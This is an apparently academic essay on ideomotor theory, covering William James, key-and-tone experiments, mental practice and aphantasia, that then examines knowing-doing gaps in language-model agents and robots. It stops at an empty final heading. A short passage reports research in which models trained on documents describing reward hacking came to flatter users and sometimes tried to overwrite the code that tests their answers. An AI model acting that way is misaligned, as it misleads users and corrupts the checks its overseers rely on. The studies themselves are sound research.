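A golfer may picture the ball dropping into the hole before she swings. Mental images like hers are the best candidates for goal representations that move the body directly, because imagining a movement seems closer to making it than describing it does. Ideomotor theory holds that imagining or anticipating the perceived effect of a movement tends to produce the movement. The philosopher and psychologist William James gave the theory its best-known early statement in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890).

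### Ideas that turn into movement

James's main example is getting out of bed on a freezing morning. Someone may lie there for an hour telling himself that he must get up. Then he starts thinking about the day ahead and forgets the warmth of the bed and the cold of the room. The thought that he mustn't lie there any longer comes back, and he finds that he has got up. James denied that any decision or effort came between the thought and the movement. The thought could have moved him all along, but his awareness of the warmth and the cold had prevented it.

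He concluded that every representation of a movement produces that movement to some degree, and does so fully unless an opposing representation is present. As a test, he suggested imagining that you are bending your finger while you keep it straight. The finger soon tingles but doesn't move, because keeping it straight is also part of what you have in mind. If you drop that idea, the finger bends.

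Many psychologists of the time, including Wilhelm Wundt, thought that people feel the nervous energy going out to their muscles, and that the mind needs this feeling, as well as an idea of the movement, to tell which muscles to use. James replied that a sudden touch can make a muscle contract without this feeling, so an idea might do the same. He also thought the feeling wouldn't help in choosing a movement, because someone with only a vague idea of the movement wouldn't know which feeling went with it.

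James's law is hard to test, because he said that whenever an idea fails to produce action, another idea has blocked it. That is plausible for the man in bed but not for Tom, who may hear the minuet clearly in his head, have no opposing thought, and still be unable to play it. *Elementary Features of Volition*, an early twentieth-century psychology textbook chapter, describes the same difficulty. Its author says that if he decided to go to the piano and play a sonata, his willing would be "a mere burlesque", because he can't play.

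James could answer that Tom doesn't have the right kind of image. He distinguished the feelings that a movement causes in the moving parts of the body from its more distant effects, such as a sound. Beginners have to think about the means, as when a singer thinks about her throat or a pianist about where the note is on the keyboard. With practice, the singer comes to think only of the perfect sound, and the marksman only of the target. James explained that the mechanism of association becomes so good that each small difference in the thought of the end produces the right difference in movement. On this account, the sound of the minuet could move Ruth's fingers but not Tom's. So James accepted much of the competence claim for images of distant effects.

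James thought that simple movements require experience but not practice. He was once on a railway platform with a small child when an express train went past. The child turned pale, burst into tears and ran to hide his face against James, who thought the boy was almost as astonished by his own behaviour as by the train. James held that someone can want to make a movement only after it has first happened in some such way, by reflex or at random, and left a memory.

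### Starting a movement and keeping it going

James also collected medical cases in which patients could start a movement but had trouble controlling it. The physician Strümpell treated a boy who had no feeling in his limbs. With his eyes shut, the boy could raise his arm when asked and hold it up, but after a minute or two it began to sink without his noticing, and he insisted that he could still keep it up. When someone held his fingers still, he thought he was opening and closing his hand. With his eyes open, he controlled his movements much better, but he had to watch his arm throughout each one.

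The boy presumably had much the same idea of a raised arm whether or not he could see it. The idea was enough to raise his arm, but he also needed to notice when it sank. James concluded that a person with no sense of his own movements might begin well but would soon go wrong. This limits what an image can do even if ideomotor theory is correct. Practical competence includes adjusting to circumstances, and an image of the result can guide those adjustments only if the agent can compare it with what is happening.

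### The keys and the tones

According to modern ideomotor theory, a person first learns to associate a movement, often made by chance, with its effects. Thinking of those effects later activates the movement, because the association works in both directions. Kunde, Koch and Hoffmann (2004) describe a radical version, on which anticipating an action's sensory effects is the *only* way to select or start it intentionally. They also said that experiments had not yet established the theory's basic claims well.

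*Effect anticipation and action control* (Elsner and Hommel, 2001) reports four experiments on the theory. Participants pressed a left or a right key, choosing freely each time. One key always produced a high tone and the other a low tone, and the experimenters told participants that the tones were irrelevant. After about 200 presses, the tones became signals to respond. If participants had associated the left key with the high tone, hearing that tone should prompt them to press the left key.

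In the first experiment, participants had to press an assigned key for each tone. *Action-Effect Bindings and Ideomotor Learning in Intention- and Stimulus-Based Actions* reports that they responded faster if the assigned key was the one that had produced the tone than if it was the other key. In the remaining experiments, participants heard a tone and pressed whichever key they liked, and they tended to choose the key that had produced it. They could have done this deliberately, so in the fourth experiment participants also had to count backwards in threes.

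Janczyk, Giesen and colleagues (2022), in *Perception and action as viewed from the Theory of Event Coding*, repeated one of the free-choice experiments in four German laboratories. They also used a chime that told participants not to respond, so that nobody could settle on a key before hearing the sound. The 110 participants in the analysis chose the matching key 57.5 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The effect, measured as the average difference from chance divided by the spread between participants, was about half as large as in 2001 (0.49, down from 0.94).

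Individual scores behind that average ranged from 25 to 99 per cent. Seven people chose the matching key more than nine times out of ten, which suggests that they were following a strategy. When Janczyk and colleagues left these people out and relaxed another of their criteria, the average fell to 54.7 per cent, still more than chance would explain.

Sun, Custers and colleagues (2020), in *Ideomotor Action*, found a similar pattern. In their free-choice experiment, participants who had been told nothing about the tones chose the matching key 61.5 per cent of the time. Those who had been told which key caused which tone chose it 70 per cent of the time, but the difference could easily have been chance. Most participants responded more or less at random, but a considerable number matched the tones very often, some almost perfectly. About 85 per cent could say afterwards which key had produced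 which tone.

So some participants may have known that the left key made the high tone and decided to press it when they heard that tone. *The role of modal and amodal representations* also found that results fell into two groups, and suggests that people in such experiments could be learning propositions. If so, a belief-desire theorist can explain these participants' choices by what they believed and wanted, without appealing to an image that triggers movement by itself.

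### Tests that leave less room for strategy

An automatic link should also affect people who have no choice about which key to press. Sun and colleagues tested this by giving participants a rule that matched the earlier pairing in one block of trials and reversed it in another. Participants' speed did not differ between the two rules. Those who began with the reversed rule made more errors in their first block, but they may just have had trouble switching to a new rule. In two further experiments, a separate signal told participants which key to press while a tone played. Across all the forced-choice tests, Sun and colleagues found no convincing sign that the tones triggered responses. They concluded that people learn these associations spontaneously but may not automatically act on them.

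Ahrens, Liesefeld and colleagues (2026), in *An attempt to replicate action-effect learning and its generalization without stimulus-stimulus learning*, used pictures instead of tones. In the first of their three experiments, 30 participants pressed two keys. One always produced a picture of a banana and the other a picture of a pig. Later they saw one of the pictures, then two rectangles, and had to press the key on the side of the green one. They took 355 milliseconds when the required key was the one that had produced the picture and 354 when it wasn't.

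In the second experiment, each key press during the test again produced its picture, to strengthen the association. Participants were now 17 milliseconds slower when the picture matched, the opposite of what ideomotor theory predicts. The third experiment closely followed an earlier study by Esser and colleagues, in which a highlighted box showed participants which key to press during learning. Participants responded 13 milliseconds faster when the picture matched. But they had seen each picture right after a particular box, so they might have learned to associate the picture with the box rather than the key press.

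These failures don't rule out automatic links. Janczyk and colleagues cite several experiments in which people with no choice of key responded faster after the matching effect, including one in which the effect appeared too faintly or briefly for them to be aware of it. The results seem to depend heavily on the task. Some researchers think the links influence people only while they are choosing what to do, not when they are simply responding to a signal. If so, the links would be useful for carrying out intentions, but an idea would need more than the absence of opposing ideas to produce movement.

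It is also unclear how far such links extend. Ahrens and colleagues open with the example of someone who presses the button on an unfamiliar coffee machine because a similar button has produced coffee before. She might press it whether she wanted a cappuccino or a black coffee. But in their third experiment, people who had learned that a key produced a banana were hardly faster at pressing it after seeing a pineapple. Esser and colleagues had found that the effect extended to similar pictures, and the results of other studies conflict too. If each link covers only the exact effect someone has experienced, such links can't explain how Ruth plays a phrase she has never heard before.

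### Hearing an effect and anticipating it

In all these experiments, participants heard or saw the effect before they responded. Paelecke and Kunde (2007) distinguish between activating the representation of an effect from outside, by presenting the effect, and activating it from within. James's theory is mainly about activation from within, since the man in bed gets up because of a thought and not because he sees himself standing.

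Wilfried Kunde found a way to study anticipation without presenting the effect first, and Janczyk and colleagues repeated his experiment with 120 people. Participants pressed one of four keys arranged in a row, depending on the colour of a circle. Each press lit up one of four boxes on the screen. The box was in the same position as the key in one half of the experiment and two positions away in the other. It lit up only after the press, so seeing it couldn't have affected that press. People still responded 15 milliseconds faster when the positions matched, so they must have been anticipating the box in some way, although it had nothing to do with their task.

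This is better evidence for ideomotor theory than the experiments with tones, though the effect was only about a third as large as in Kunde's original study. It was also absent from the fastest fifth of responses and grew as responses got slower. The anticipation may take time to affect the hand. But if people can press the right key before the anticipation has any effect, they don't need to anticipate *this* result to press it. A defender of the radical version can reply that people anticipated how the press would feel, which the experiment didn't vary.

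These participants already knew how to press a key. They learned what each key did, and the tone or picture could then, at most, help select a movement they could already make. Showing that images can replace competence would require an experiment in which people imagine a movement they can't make.

### Imagining a movement one can't make

Athletes and musicians often rehearse in their heads, which psychologists call mental practice. James Driskell, Carolyn Copper and Aidan Moran combined the results of earlier studies in a 1994 meta-analysis and found that mental practice improves performance, though less than physical practice does. Adam Toth and colleagues followed this up in 2020 with newer studies and again found a benefit, but a small one.

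In the 1994 analysis, novices gained more from mental practice on tasks that mostly require thinking, such as learning the order of a sequence, than on those that mostly require physical control. The kind of task mattered less for experienced people. Tom could therefore probably learn the order of the notes by imagining it, but he already knows the order. Ruth could use an afternoon without a piano to improve how a passage flows by imagining it.

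Most novices in such studies can already do some version of the task. A novice at darts, for example, has thrown things before. In 2004 Theo Mulder and colleagues studied moving the big toe sideways, away from the other toes, which many adults can't do at all. Imagining the movement helped participants who could already do it to some extent, but only physical practice helped those who couldn't.

This is the most direct evidence for the competence claim. The participants who couldn't move their toes had a goal, understood the movement and spent time imagining it, but made no progress until they tried it physically. It seems that imagining can strengthen a connection between a goal and a movement but can't easily create one.

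An ideomotor theorist can reasonably reply that these participants weren't imagining the movement in the relevant sense. They could picture a toe moving sideways, but they had never felt their own toe do so, and on James's view they had no memory from which to form an image of that feeling. If someone had moved their toes for them, they might have learned how it felt. This reply preserves the theory, but the theorist must concede that people need some experience of a movement before they can form the image that produces it. The reply also faces a worry like Glick's about practical modes of presentation, because being able to make the movement may be what allows someone to imagine it in the right way.

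Words might also link an action to an effect without practice or imagination. In *Unintentional response priming from verbal action–effect instructions*, participants were given a sentence connecting a key press with an effect, such as the screen turning blue. In the first experiment, the sentence seemed to influence how they later responded to that effect, but only in their errors, and the experiment had too few participants to detect such a small influence reliably. Even a firm result wouldn't show that words can help people move a toe they couldn't move before, because the participants already knew how to press the key.

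### People who report no images

People with aphantasia say they can't voluntarily form mental images. Adam Zeman and colleagues introduced the name in 2015, although psychologists had described such people since the nineteenth century. Many discover only as adults that other people literally mean it when they talk about picturing something. They dress, drive and cook like anyone else. If every intentional action required a conscious image of its effect, they would find these tasks very difficult.

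Aphantasia may still affect how people simulate movement. In a 2024 study, William Dupont and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to the part of the brain that controls movement and measured how strongly a muscle responded. In people with ordinary imagery, the response was stronger while they imagined making a movement than while they rested, but people with aphantasia showed no such increase. This suggests that their motor system prepares less, or not at all, for an imagined movement, and not just that they fail to notice imagining it.

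The philosopher Bence Nanay argues that mental imagery can be unconscious. He understands imagery as perceptual processing without matching input from the senses, which could occur without the person's awareness. If he is right, at least some people with aphantasia might have images that guide their actions. His view fits Kunde's experiment well, since participants could have anticipated a lit box without consciously picturing it.

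The reply makes ideomotor theory harder to refute. People can't report unconscious images, so psychologists must detect them in other ways, such as by their effects on the brain or on the speed of a response. Dupont and colleagues used such a measure and found evidence against unconscious motor imagery in the people they tested, at least when those people were trying to imagine. Nanay could answer that the same people might have unconscious images when they actually act, or that aphantasia takes different forms.

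Repeating Kunde's experiment with people who have aphantasia would help decide between these possibilities. If they too were faster when the box matched the key, they would be anticipating effects without conscious images. If they were no faster but could press the keys just as well, people could act without conscious images or anticipation. For now, conscious images appear unnecessary for ordinary action, but unconscious anticipation may well play a part in it.

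### Imagination as a link between intention and movement

Even if people can act without images, an image might help when they have one. In 2015 Corrado Sinigaglia and Stephen Butterfill proposed that imagining an action can link an intention to a motor representation. Their example is a surgeon who rehearses a grip in her imagination. The proposal is attractive because imagining seems to resemble both. Ruth can decide to imagine a trill and think about the result, as she can with an intention, and she also seems to use some of the processes that would move her fingers.

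Mylopoulos and Pacherie's objection about translation applies here too, since something has to turn Ruth's intention into the right imagined movement. According to Christensen, they also object that people normally have no conscious access to their motor representations, so Ruth could not use her imagination to pick one out.

Christensen, who accepts that the brain translates intentions into motor representations, thinks neither objection is fatal. He says recent evidence shows that people can be conscious of some motor representations. He still finds the proposal incomplete, since imagining is only one of many ways thought and motor control interact. If the brain can translate intentions this way, it could presumably do so without Ruth imagining anything.

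It is also unclear what an imagined movement contains. When Ruth imagines a trill, she might activate only her schema for it, which would help her choose the trill but leave her motor system to supply the details when she played it. Mulder's study suggests a similar limit, since the participants with no control over the toe apparently had no learned movement for their imagination to connect with.

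### Learned links and innate ones

The best-supported part of modern ideomotor theory is that people learn which effects follow their movements, often without trying to. Janczyk and colleagues cite a study by Uta Wolfensteller and Hannes Ruge in which this learning reliably affected response times after only eight repetitions. It would be odd to call the experience of eight key presses training. If the competence claim means that every link between a goal and a movement needs long practice, these results count against it.

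Hoffmann, Lenhard and colleagues (2009) give a reason to think that links between movements and their distant effects have to be learned. The same movement can have many distant effects, so it is unlikely to have a built-in connection with any of them. Pressing down a finger may sound a note, type a letter or ring a doorbell, and nobody could be born knowing which. But the argument is weaker for the way a movement feels. Bending a finger feels much the same whatever the finger is pressing, so a person could be born with a connection between that feeling and the movement.

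James thought that even this connection required experience, because nobody can foresee a feeling she has never had. But an infant might want a toy in her hand without knowing how reaching for it will feel. If her nervous system already connected seeing and wanting the toy with a movement of her arm, she could reach for it without remembering an earlier reach. James accepted that some connections are built in, since he thought that one made the child on the platform run from the train. But he denied that they could produce a *voluntary* movement the first time, and this denial depends on his assumption that the agent must foresee the movement itself and not just its result.

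The experiments with keys and tones can't test this assumption, because the adults in them had been moving their fingers at will for years.

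## Experiments on artificial agents that describe an action and fail to perform it

Researchers have more control over artificial agents than over human adults, because they can choose what an agent learns from and make it write out its reasons before each action. Many of these agents use language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by training on large amounts of it. Other software then carries out the actions the model writes.

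Some of these agents show a knowing-doing gap, in which a model writes the correct action and then takes a different one. This differs from Tom's failure to act on a correct description, because Tom has to move ten fingers, while a model that has just written that the yellow button is best only has to write "yellow" again.

### Choosing between buttons

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) used a multi-armed bandit, a standard test of learning by trial and error, to measure the gap between describing an action and performing it. The model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can from several buttons, each of which gives random rewards around its own fixed average. It has to divide the presses between the button that has given the best rewards so far and buttons it has hardly tried.

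A well-known method called UCB, for "upper confidence bound", gives each button a score. The score is the button's average reward so far plus a bonus, which shrinks as the player presses that button more often. The player then presses the button with the highest score. In the examples that Schmied and colleagues wrote for training, the bonus is the square root of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of times the player has pressed the button. One of their rounds looks like this:

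| Button | Presses | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1 | −1.91 | 1 | −0.91 |
| Green | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 2.41 |
| Red | 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 1.45 |
| Yellow | 0 | none | unlimited | unlimited |
| Orange | 0 | none | unlimited | unlimited |

Green has the best score of the buttons already pressed, but UCB requires the player to try every button first, so the correct choice is yellow or orange. Some rounds later, green averages 0.54 over four presses and red averages 1.13 over three. Green's score is 0.54 + 0.50 = 1.04 and red's is 1.13 + 0.58 = 1.71, so red ranks above green under UCB.

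The main test used Gemma 2 27B, a fairly small model that Google released in 2024. It has 27 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model played 64 games of 50 rounds, and in each round it had to write down the UCB method, calculate the scores and act on them. The researchers counted its reasoning as correct if its calculation gave the highest score to the button that really had the highest score. They called a choice greedy if the model pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried when an untried one was better.

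Schmied and colleagues report in their main text that 87 per cent of the model's rationales were correct, but give the figure as 89 per cent in an appendix. In about 21 per cent of all rounds, the model gave a correct rationale and then pressed the best button. In another 58 per cent, it did so but made the greedy choice. After a correct rationale, it therefore chose the best button about a quarter of the time and the greedy one nearly two thirds of the time.

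These figures may reflect a bias against untried options rather than a general failure to act on conclusions. Once the model has tried every button, the greedy choice is also the best choice, and the researchers count it as best. The greedy error is therefore possible only while some button remains untried. In ordinary play with ten buttons, Gemma 2 27B tried about six or seven and then almost stopped trying new ones. A model that never presses the last three buttons makes the same mistake in every remaining round, so this bias could account for much of the 58 per cent.

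The bias persisted even when the researchers told the model in strong terms to follow the method and to prefer untried buttons. They measured the gap only in the 27B model, because the 2B and 9B versions had trouble calculating the scores. In a related test, the 2B version had a cruder bias. When one button appeared very often in the record of past choices, the model usually chose it again, even if its rewards were poor. This resembles the behavior of the overtrained rats that kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted.

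### What practice changed

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever led to reward. The models wrote out their reasoning, pressed a button and learned from the result. The share of available buttons that the 2B model tried fell over the first 10,000 updates, but after 30,000 it was 12 percentage points higher than before training. The 2B model also became less likely to copy a frequent choice.

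In noughts and crosses, with a win scored as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the model's average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75. Against a strong search program, it went from losing almost every game to drawing on average. It needed a list of the legal moves to play this well; without the list, it averaged 0.45 against the random opponent.

The researchers say this training narrowed the knowing-doing gap. However, their main results are about rewards and exploration, and they don't compare the trained models' rationales with their choices. The training clearly helped, but a model can earn higher rewards by reasoning better or by following its reasoning more closely, and it is harder to say which of these improved.

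Two of their other experiments bear more directly on the competence claim. In one, they trained the 2B model on 32,000 games played by the UCB method. One version of the training data included the written calculations, and the other only the choices. The model came close to UCB's results with either version, so it could learn to choose well without explaining its choices. This fits Ryle's view that a skilled player need not recite maxims.

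In the other, software made the model press every button once at the start, and Gemma 2 27B then played almost as well as UCB without further training. The software took over the part of the task that the model did badly, much as Otto's notebook replaces his memory. So practice wasn't the only way to close the gap.

### Information inside a model

A model's written reasons may differ from the information it uses. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked for that information in the model's internal states, the long lists of numbers it calculates while producing an answer. They used probes, simple formulas trained to predict a hidden fact from these numbers. Following game theory, they call what a probe finds a "belief", though they say it need not be a belief in the philosophical sense.

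The experiments tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in three kinds of game. In the simplest, the model and an opponent repeatedly choose A or B at the same time. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability, which the model has to infer from earlier rounds. Suppose the model gets 6 points if both players choose A, 2 if it chooses A and the opponent chooses B, and 4 whenever it chooses B. If the opponent chooses A 70 per cent of the time, choosing A is worth 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 points on average, compared with 4 for B, so the model should choose A.

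Sobotka and colleagues compared the models' choices with the best choices given the probes' estimates of the opponent. Acting on those estimates would have raised the payoff in about 95 per cent of games. Llama would have gained 96.2 per cent of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the opponent's mixture. Its actual choices closed only 34.4 per cent of the gap between random and best play.

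This doesn't quite show that Llama had worked out the opponent's strategy and then ignored it. That strategy is close to a simple count of past choices, and a predictor trained directly on the history in the prompt did almost as well as the probe, so the probe may have done some of the counting itself. The probe did much better than such a predictor on other hidden facts, such as the type of opponent, but the payoff test didn't use those facts. The researchers found the same pattern when they asked the models in words what the opponent would do, which is better evidence that the models had information they could use.

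The prompt also told the models to answer with a single letter and nothing else. A person who had to choose instantly might do worse than she could by acting on her considered estimate of her opponent. So the experiment tests how models act without writing out their reasoning, whereas Gemma 2 made its greedy choices after writing out the whole calculation.

The researchers tested whether the internal information influenced choices by shifting the internal states in the direction that the probe associated with a different opponent. In the repeated games, this moved the model's choices closer to those it makes against such an opponent in about 70 per cent of trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. In a card game, the same intervention had almost no reliable effect on gpt-oss. They conclude that this information can influence the models' actions, but that the models make little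 use of it.

Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt changed the models' choices a good deal but didn't consistently improve their payoffs, which it should have done if the path were the only problem. The models also tended to favour one letter over the other for no good reason. So they may also have had trouble with the last step, working out what to do about a given opponent.

In another experiment, the researchers made the opponent's type harder to infer by increasing the number of steps needed. With three steps, the probes detected the least information about the type, yet the larger models chose the best action more often than with one step. These models may have responded directly to the history and payoffs without working out the type.

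### Saying which tools a task needs

A language-model agent often has tools, such as a search engine or a weather service. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, tested whether agents use the tools they list as necessary. The researchers gave 1,076 tasks to 18 models in two conditions. In the first, a model couldn't act and had to list the tools the task required. In the second, it could do the task, and the researchers recorded which tools it used.

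Each list's score is the number of tools it shares with the correct list divided by the number of different tools on the two lists combined. For example, if someone asks for the capital of France and today's weather there, the correct list contains only the weather service, because a model should already know the capital. A model that uses both the weather service and a search engine scores one half.

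On tasks that always need a tool, the ordinary version of Qwen3 235B scored 98.71 out of 100 for listing tools but 57.26 for using them. A version trained to reason at length before answering scored 97.65 and 97.19, which narrowed the gap from about 41 points to less than half a point. It also completed 98 per cent of these tasks correctly, compared with 64 per cent for the ordinary version.

This is the clearest case in which a change in training nearly removed a knowing-doing gap, but reasoning doesn't always have this effect. DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, scored 98.60 for listing tools and 55.91 for using them. On tasks that need no tool, GPT-5 scored 94.22 for recognising that none was needed, but 58.54 when it was free to act.

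An unnecessary tool call is less clearly a failure to act on knowledge. Li and colleagues count translation and summarising as things a model can do by itself, but if it has a translation tool, using it may be wasteful or just cautious. Qwen3-Max used tools in most of the tasks that didn't need them, but it rarely failed to do what it was asked, completing 96 per cent of all the tasks in that group.

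The ordinary Qwen3 235B showed the reverse of a knowing-doing gap on the same tasks, scoring 8.04 when it had to list the tools it needed and 45.48 when it acted. It usually listed tools for tasks that it often then did without them, so its written answers understated its competence.

### Not knowing and not acting

An agent may also do badly because it misunderstands its situation. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) presents a task designed to distinguish this from a failure to act. The agent manages stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Six hidden conditions affect its costs: demand, the supplier's reliability, freight prices, congestion at the port, the quality of goods and whether a canal is open. Each week the agent receives imperfect signs of these conditions, places an order and writes down why. Shipping a unit by sea normally costs $4 and takes three weeks, while shipping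 it by air costs $15 and takes a week. Each unit of unmet demand costs $20.

Earlier tests often compared an agent with a program that could see the hidden conditions, so a poor result might only mean that the agent had less information. Deb and Krishnan instead used a reference program that receives the same weekly signs as the agent. It calculates how probable each hidden condition is, simulates about 200 possible futures and chooses the cheapest of a few actions. They also used a rule that ignores the signs and orders enough stock to reach a fixed level.

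An agent's skill score is the fraction of the cost difference between the rule and the reference program that the agent saves. In one game, the rule cost $9,101, the program $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, so Sonnet's skill score was (9,101 − 8,539) / (9,101 − 6,932), or 0.26. An agent that costs more than the rule gets a negative score.

Each of the four models played 50 games. A small language model read their weekly explanations and recorded which problems they named.

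| Model | Hidden problems named | Average skill | Games cheaper than the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

The models detected problems almost equally well, usually within a week, but responded to them very differently. The two models with negative scores named problems slightly faster than the others. When port congestion lasted several weeks and demand rose at the same time, every model ran out of stock in 34 to 43 per cent of the weeks in which it had correctly named a problem.

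That last figure may overstate how badly the models responded. All four ran out of stock more often in difficult weeks when they had named the problem than when they had missed it. Deb and Krishnan explain that the worst problems are both the easiest to notice and the hardest to deal with. A shortage can also result from an order placed weeks earlier. The skill scores are better evidence that the models responded badly, although the reference program has one advantage. It knows the true probabilities with which problems start and end, while the models had only a description of these in words, so a model could name the congestion correctly and still be wrong about how long it would last.

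The models' explanations suggest that some of them didn't know what to do. In one game, Claude Sonnet 5 had no stock left and had recognised that the port was congested. It ordered nothing, writing that 104 units were already on their way and that ordering more would make an oversized pipeline worse. Its action followed its reasoning, but the reasoning was bad because those units were stuck behind the congestion it had identified. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the opposite mistake when a canal closed for two weeks. It fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew goods in and ordered 80 more units, although 117 were already in transit and it sold about 20 a week.

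*STOCKTAKE* separates knowing what is happening from responding well, but it doesn't show whether an agent that responds badly knew the right response. Gemma 2 came closer to a knowing-doing gap in the strict sense, because its calculation identified the button it should press.

### Agents that complete long tasks

Language models couldn't complete long tasks if they usually acted against their own conclusions. In May 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, estimated that an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview succeeds at least half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 16 hours. METR warned that its measurements are unreliable for longer tasks.

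An agent that does 16 hours of a skilled person's work has to act on many intermediate conclusions, so the results with Gemma 2 can't show that language models in general describe actions without being able to perform them. But long tasks, most of them in software, also let an agent recover from mistakes. If it tries to fix a bug and changes the wrong line, a test fails and it can try again. Gemma 2 got no feedback showing what it had missed by leaving a button untried. A model could complete long tasks and still fail to perform actions it can describe when its mistakes have no visible consequences.

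Developers also train such models extensively on programming. A defender of the competence claim would expect them to act well when programming and less well when managing stock. The results are consistent with this, but these models differ from Gemma 2 in size and many other ways, so the comparison can't show that practice was the cause.

### Training on descriptions alone

Some language models can acquire a behaviour by learning a description of it, which is evidence against the competence claim. In *Taken out of Context* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on statements about invented chatbots, for example that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German. The training texts contained no examples of Pangolin's answers. When the researchers later asked a model to reply as Pangolin, without mentioning German, it could reply in German. This worked only if the training texts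 stated the fact in many different ways, and larger models did better.

In 2025, Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on invented documents about Claude's supposed tendency to exploit flaws in how developers score its work. The documents discussed this behaviour but didn't demonstrate it. After the training, the models flattered users more and occasionally tried to overwrite the code meant to test their answers. Further training of the kind developers use for commercial models removed the most serious behaviour.

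In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues varied the documents about AI used in the first stage of training models with 6.9 billion parameters. Adding documents about AI systems that behave badly made the models choose bad actions more often. Adding documents about systems that behave well reduced the rate of bad choices from 45 to 9 per cent. The models only chose between described actions, so the test provides less evidence about what they would do if they had to carry them out.

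These findings show that a model doesn't have to practise a behaviour before a description can produce it. But each model already had the abilities it required. Berglund's model could write some German, and Hu's could write code. The description changed when they used these abilities, much as a tone could lead people to press a key they already knew how to press. Similarly, telling Ruth that a composer wanted the repeat played softly would change how she played it, but telling Tom would have no effect.

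A harder test would describe an ability the model lacks. Seth Aycock and colleagues came close to this in a 2024 study of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. Earlier work had found that a model could translate Kalamang if its prompt included a grammar book. They separated the book's explanations from its translated example sentences and found that nearly all the benefit came from the examples. This supports the view that an agent needs more than a description of how to do something. It doesn't show that the agent must train by acting, because the model only read the examples and didn't practice translating.

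### Robots that receive a picture of the goal

A robot can represent a goal as an image. V-JEPA 2, which Meta researchers released in 2025, first trains on more than a million hours of video. It learns to predict an internal encoding of the missing parts of a scene rather than their pixels. At this stage it can represent a cup on a shelf and anticipate how a scene might develop, but it cannot connect a goal with a movement of a robot's arm.

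The researchers added this connection by training a second model on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. The second model predicts how the scene will change if the arm makes a given movement. To reach a goal, the system works in steps:

1. It turns the current camera image and the goal image into its internal code.
2. It considers many short sequences of movements and predicts the result of each.
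3. It selects the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal.
4. The arm makes the first movement, and the system starts again with a new camera image.

The system controlled robot arms in two laboratories that had provided none of its training data. It picked up unfamiliar objects and put them where the goal images showed them, succeeding about 65 to 80 per cent of the time. For these longer tasks, it also received images of intermediate steps.

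The comparison with mental images is useful, though in ideomotor theory an image triggers the movement a person associates with it. The robot instead has to predict what different movements would do and compare the results with its goal image. Because it looks again after each movement, it can also correct itself, which Strümpell's patient couldn't do with his eyes closed.

V-JEPA 2 supports part of the competence claim. Even a very good representation of the goal and extensive knowledge of how the world looks and moves couldn't direct the robot's arm without a model of what the arm's movements do. The robot hadn't practised these tasks in these rooms, so its training was also general, much like the connection between intention and movement that the reaching experiments suggested.

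The system needs competence, but it is less clear that all of it must come from *training*, because engineers can build some of it in. The system chooses where the robot's hand should go, and a controller that engineers designed turns this choice into joint movements. For a simple arm, engineers could also specify by hand what each movement does. A better representation helps too. V-JEPA 2.1, a 2026 successor that mainly changes how the system learns from images and video, raised the success rate for grasping by 20 percentage points, according to its developers.

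### Explaining the gap

One explanation of the knowing-doing gap is that the model lacks a competence. On this view, Gemma 2 could write out the UCB method, as Ryle's stupid chess player could recite the maxims, but hadn't learned to act on it. The success of training on expert choices supports this. But the step Gemma 2 failed at was just naming the button its own calculation had ranked first, and small models can usually copy a word from a few lines earlier. On Pavese's account, the last operation in its program seems to have been one it could execute. If Gemma 2 lacked a competence, it was probably the narrower one of trying something new when a familiar option was giving good rewards.

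Another explanation is that the model doesn't hold the belief it states, and that it writes the kind of rationale expected of it without using that rationale to choose. The ordinary Qwen3 235B fits this explanation when it lists tools and then doesn't use them. Sobotka and colleagues also found that the models' internal information was usually more accurate than their answers. But written reasoning must sometimes affect what models do. In experiments by Schmied and colleagues, a 2B model trained without written reasoning barely matched an untrained one that used it.

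The model may also have the information but route it poorly to the part of its processing that produces the action. The weak effects of altering internal states suggest this, as does work on tool use by Cheng and colleagues, which Deb and Krishnan describe. In that work, probes could find both the information that a tool was needed and the model's upcoming choice, but the two diverged in the later stages of processing. Poor routing explains Gemma 2 less well, because its conclusion was already in the text it was processing. A strong tendency to repeat rewarded choices may have outweighed that conclusion.

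No single explanation fits all the studies, and a probe alone can't decide between the explanations, since it can find information that the model never uses. Researchers could learn more by editing Gemma 2's finished rationale to recommend a different button, while leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. If no such edit changed the model's choice, the rationale wouldn't be guiding it. If the model followed the edited rationale when it recommended a familiar button but not when it recommended an untried one, the model would be using its rationale, but a bias would be overriding it for untried buttons.

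To test for poor routing, researchers could record a model's internal states in a game where A is the best choice and insert them into a game where B is best. Repeating this at successive stages of processing could show where the information stops affecting the choice. If training then strengthened the connection between the information and the choice, the model should also improve on unrelated tasks, which presumably rely on the same connection.

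Testing for a missing competence requires an action the model has never performed. Researchers could invent software with unfamiliar commands and train two copies of the same model. One copy would read many descriptions of what each command does and when to use it, while the other would use the commands and see the results. The researchers would continue training until both copies could answer the same written questions about the software equally well, then give them the same new tasks. If the copy that had only read descriptions did just as well, the competence claim would be false of such models. If it did worse, the researchers should let it write the correct command immediately before acting. If it still chose badly, poor access to what it had learned would no longer plausibly explain the failure, and the other copy would have gained something from practice that the descriptions did not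 provide.

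## What the positions imply about artificial agents

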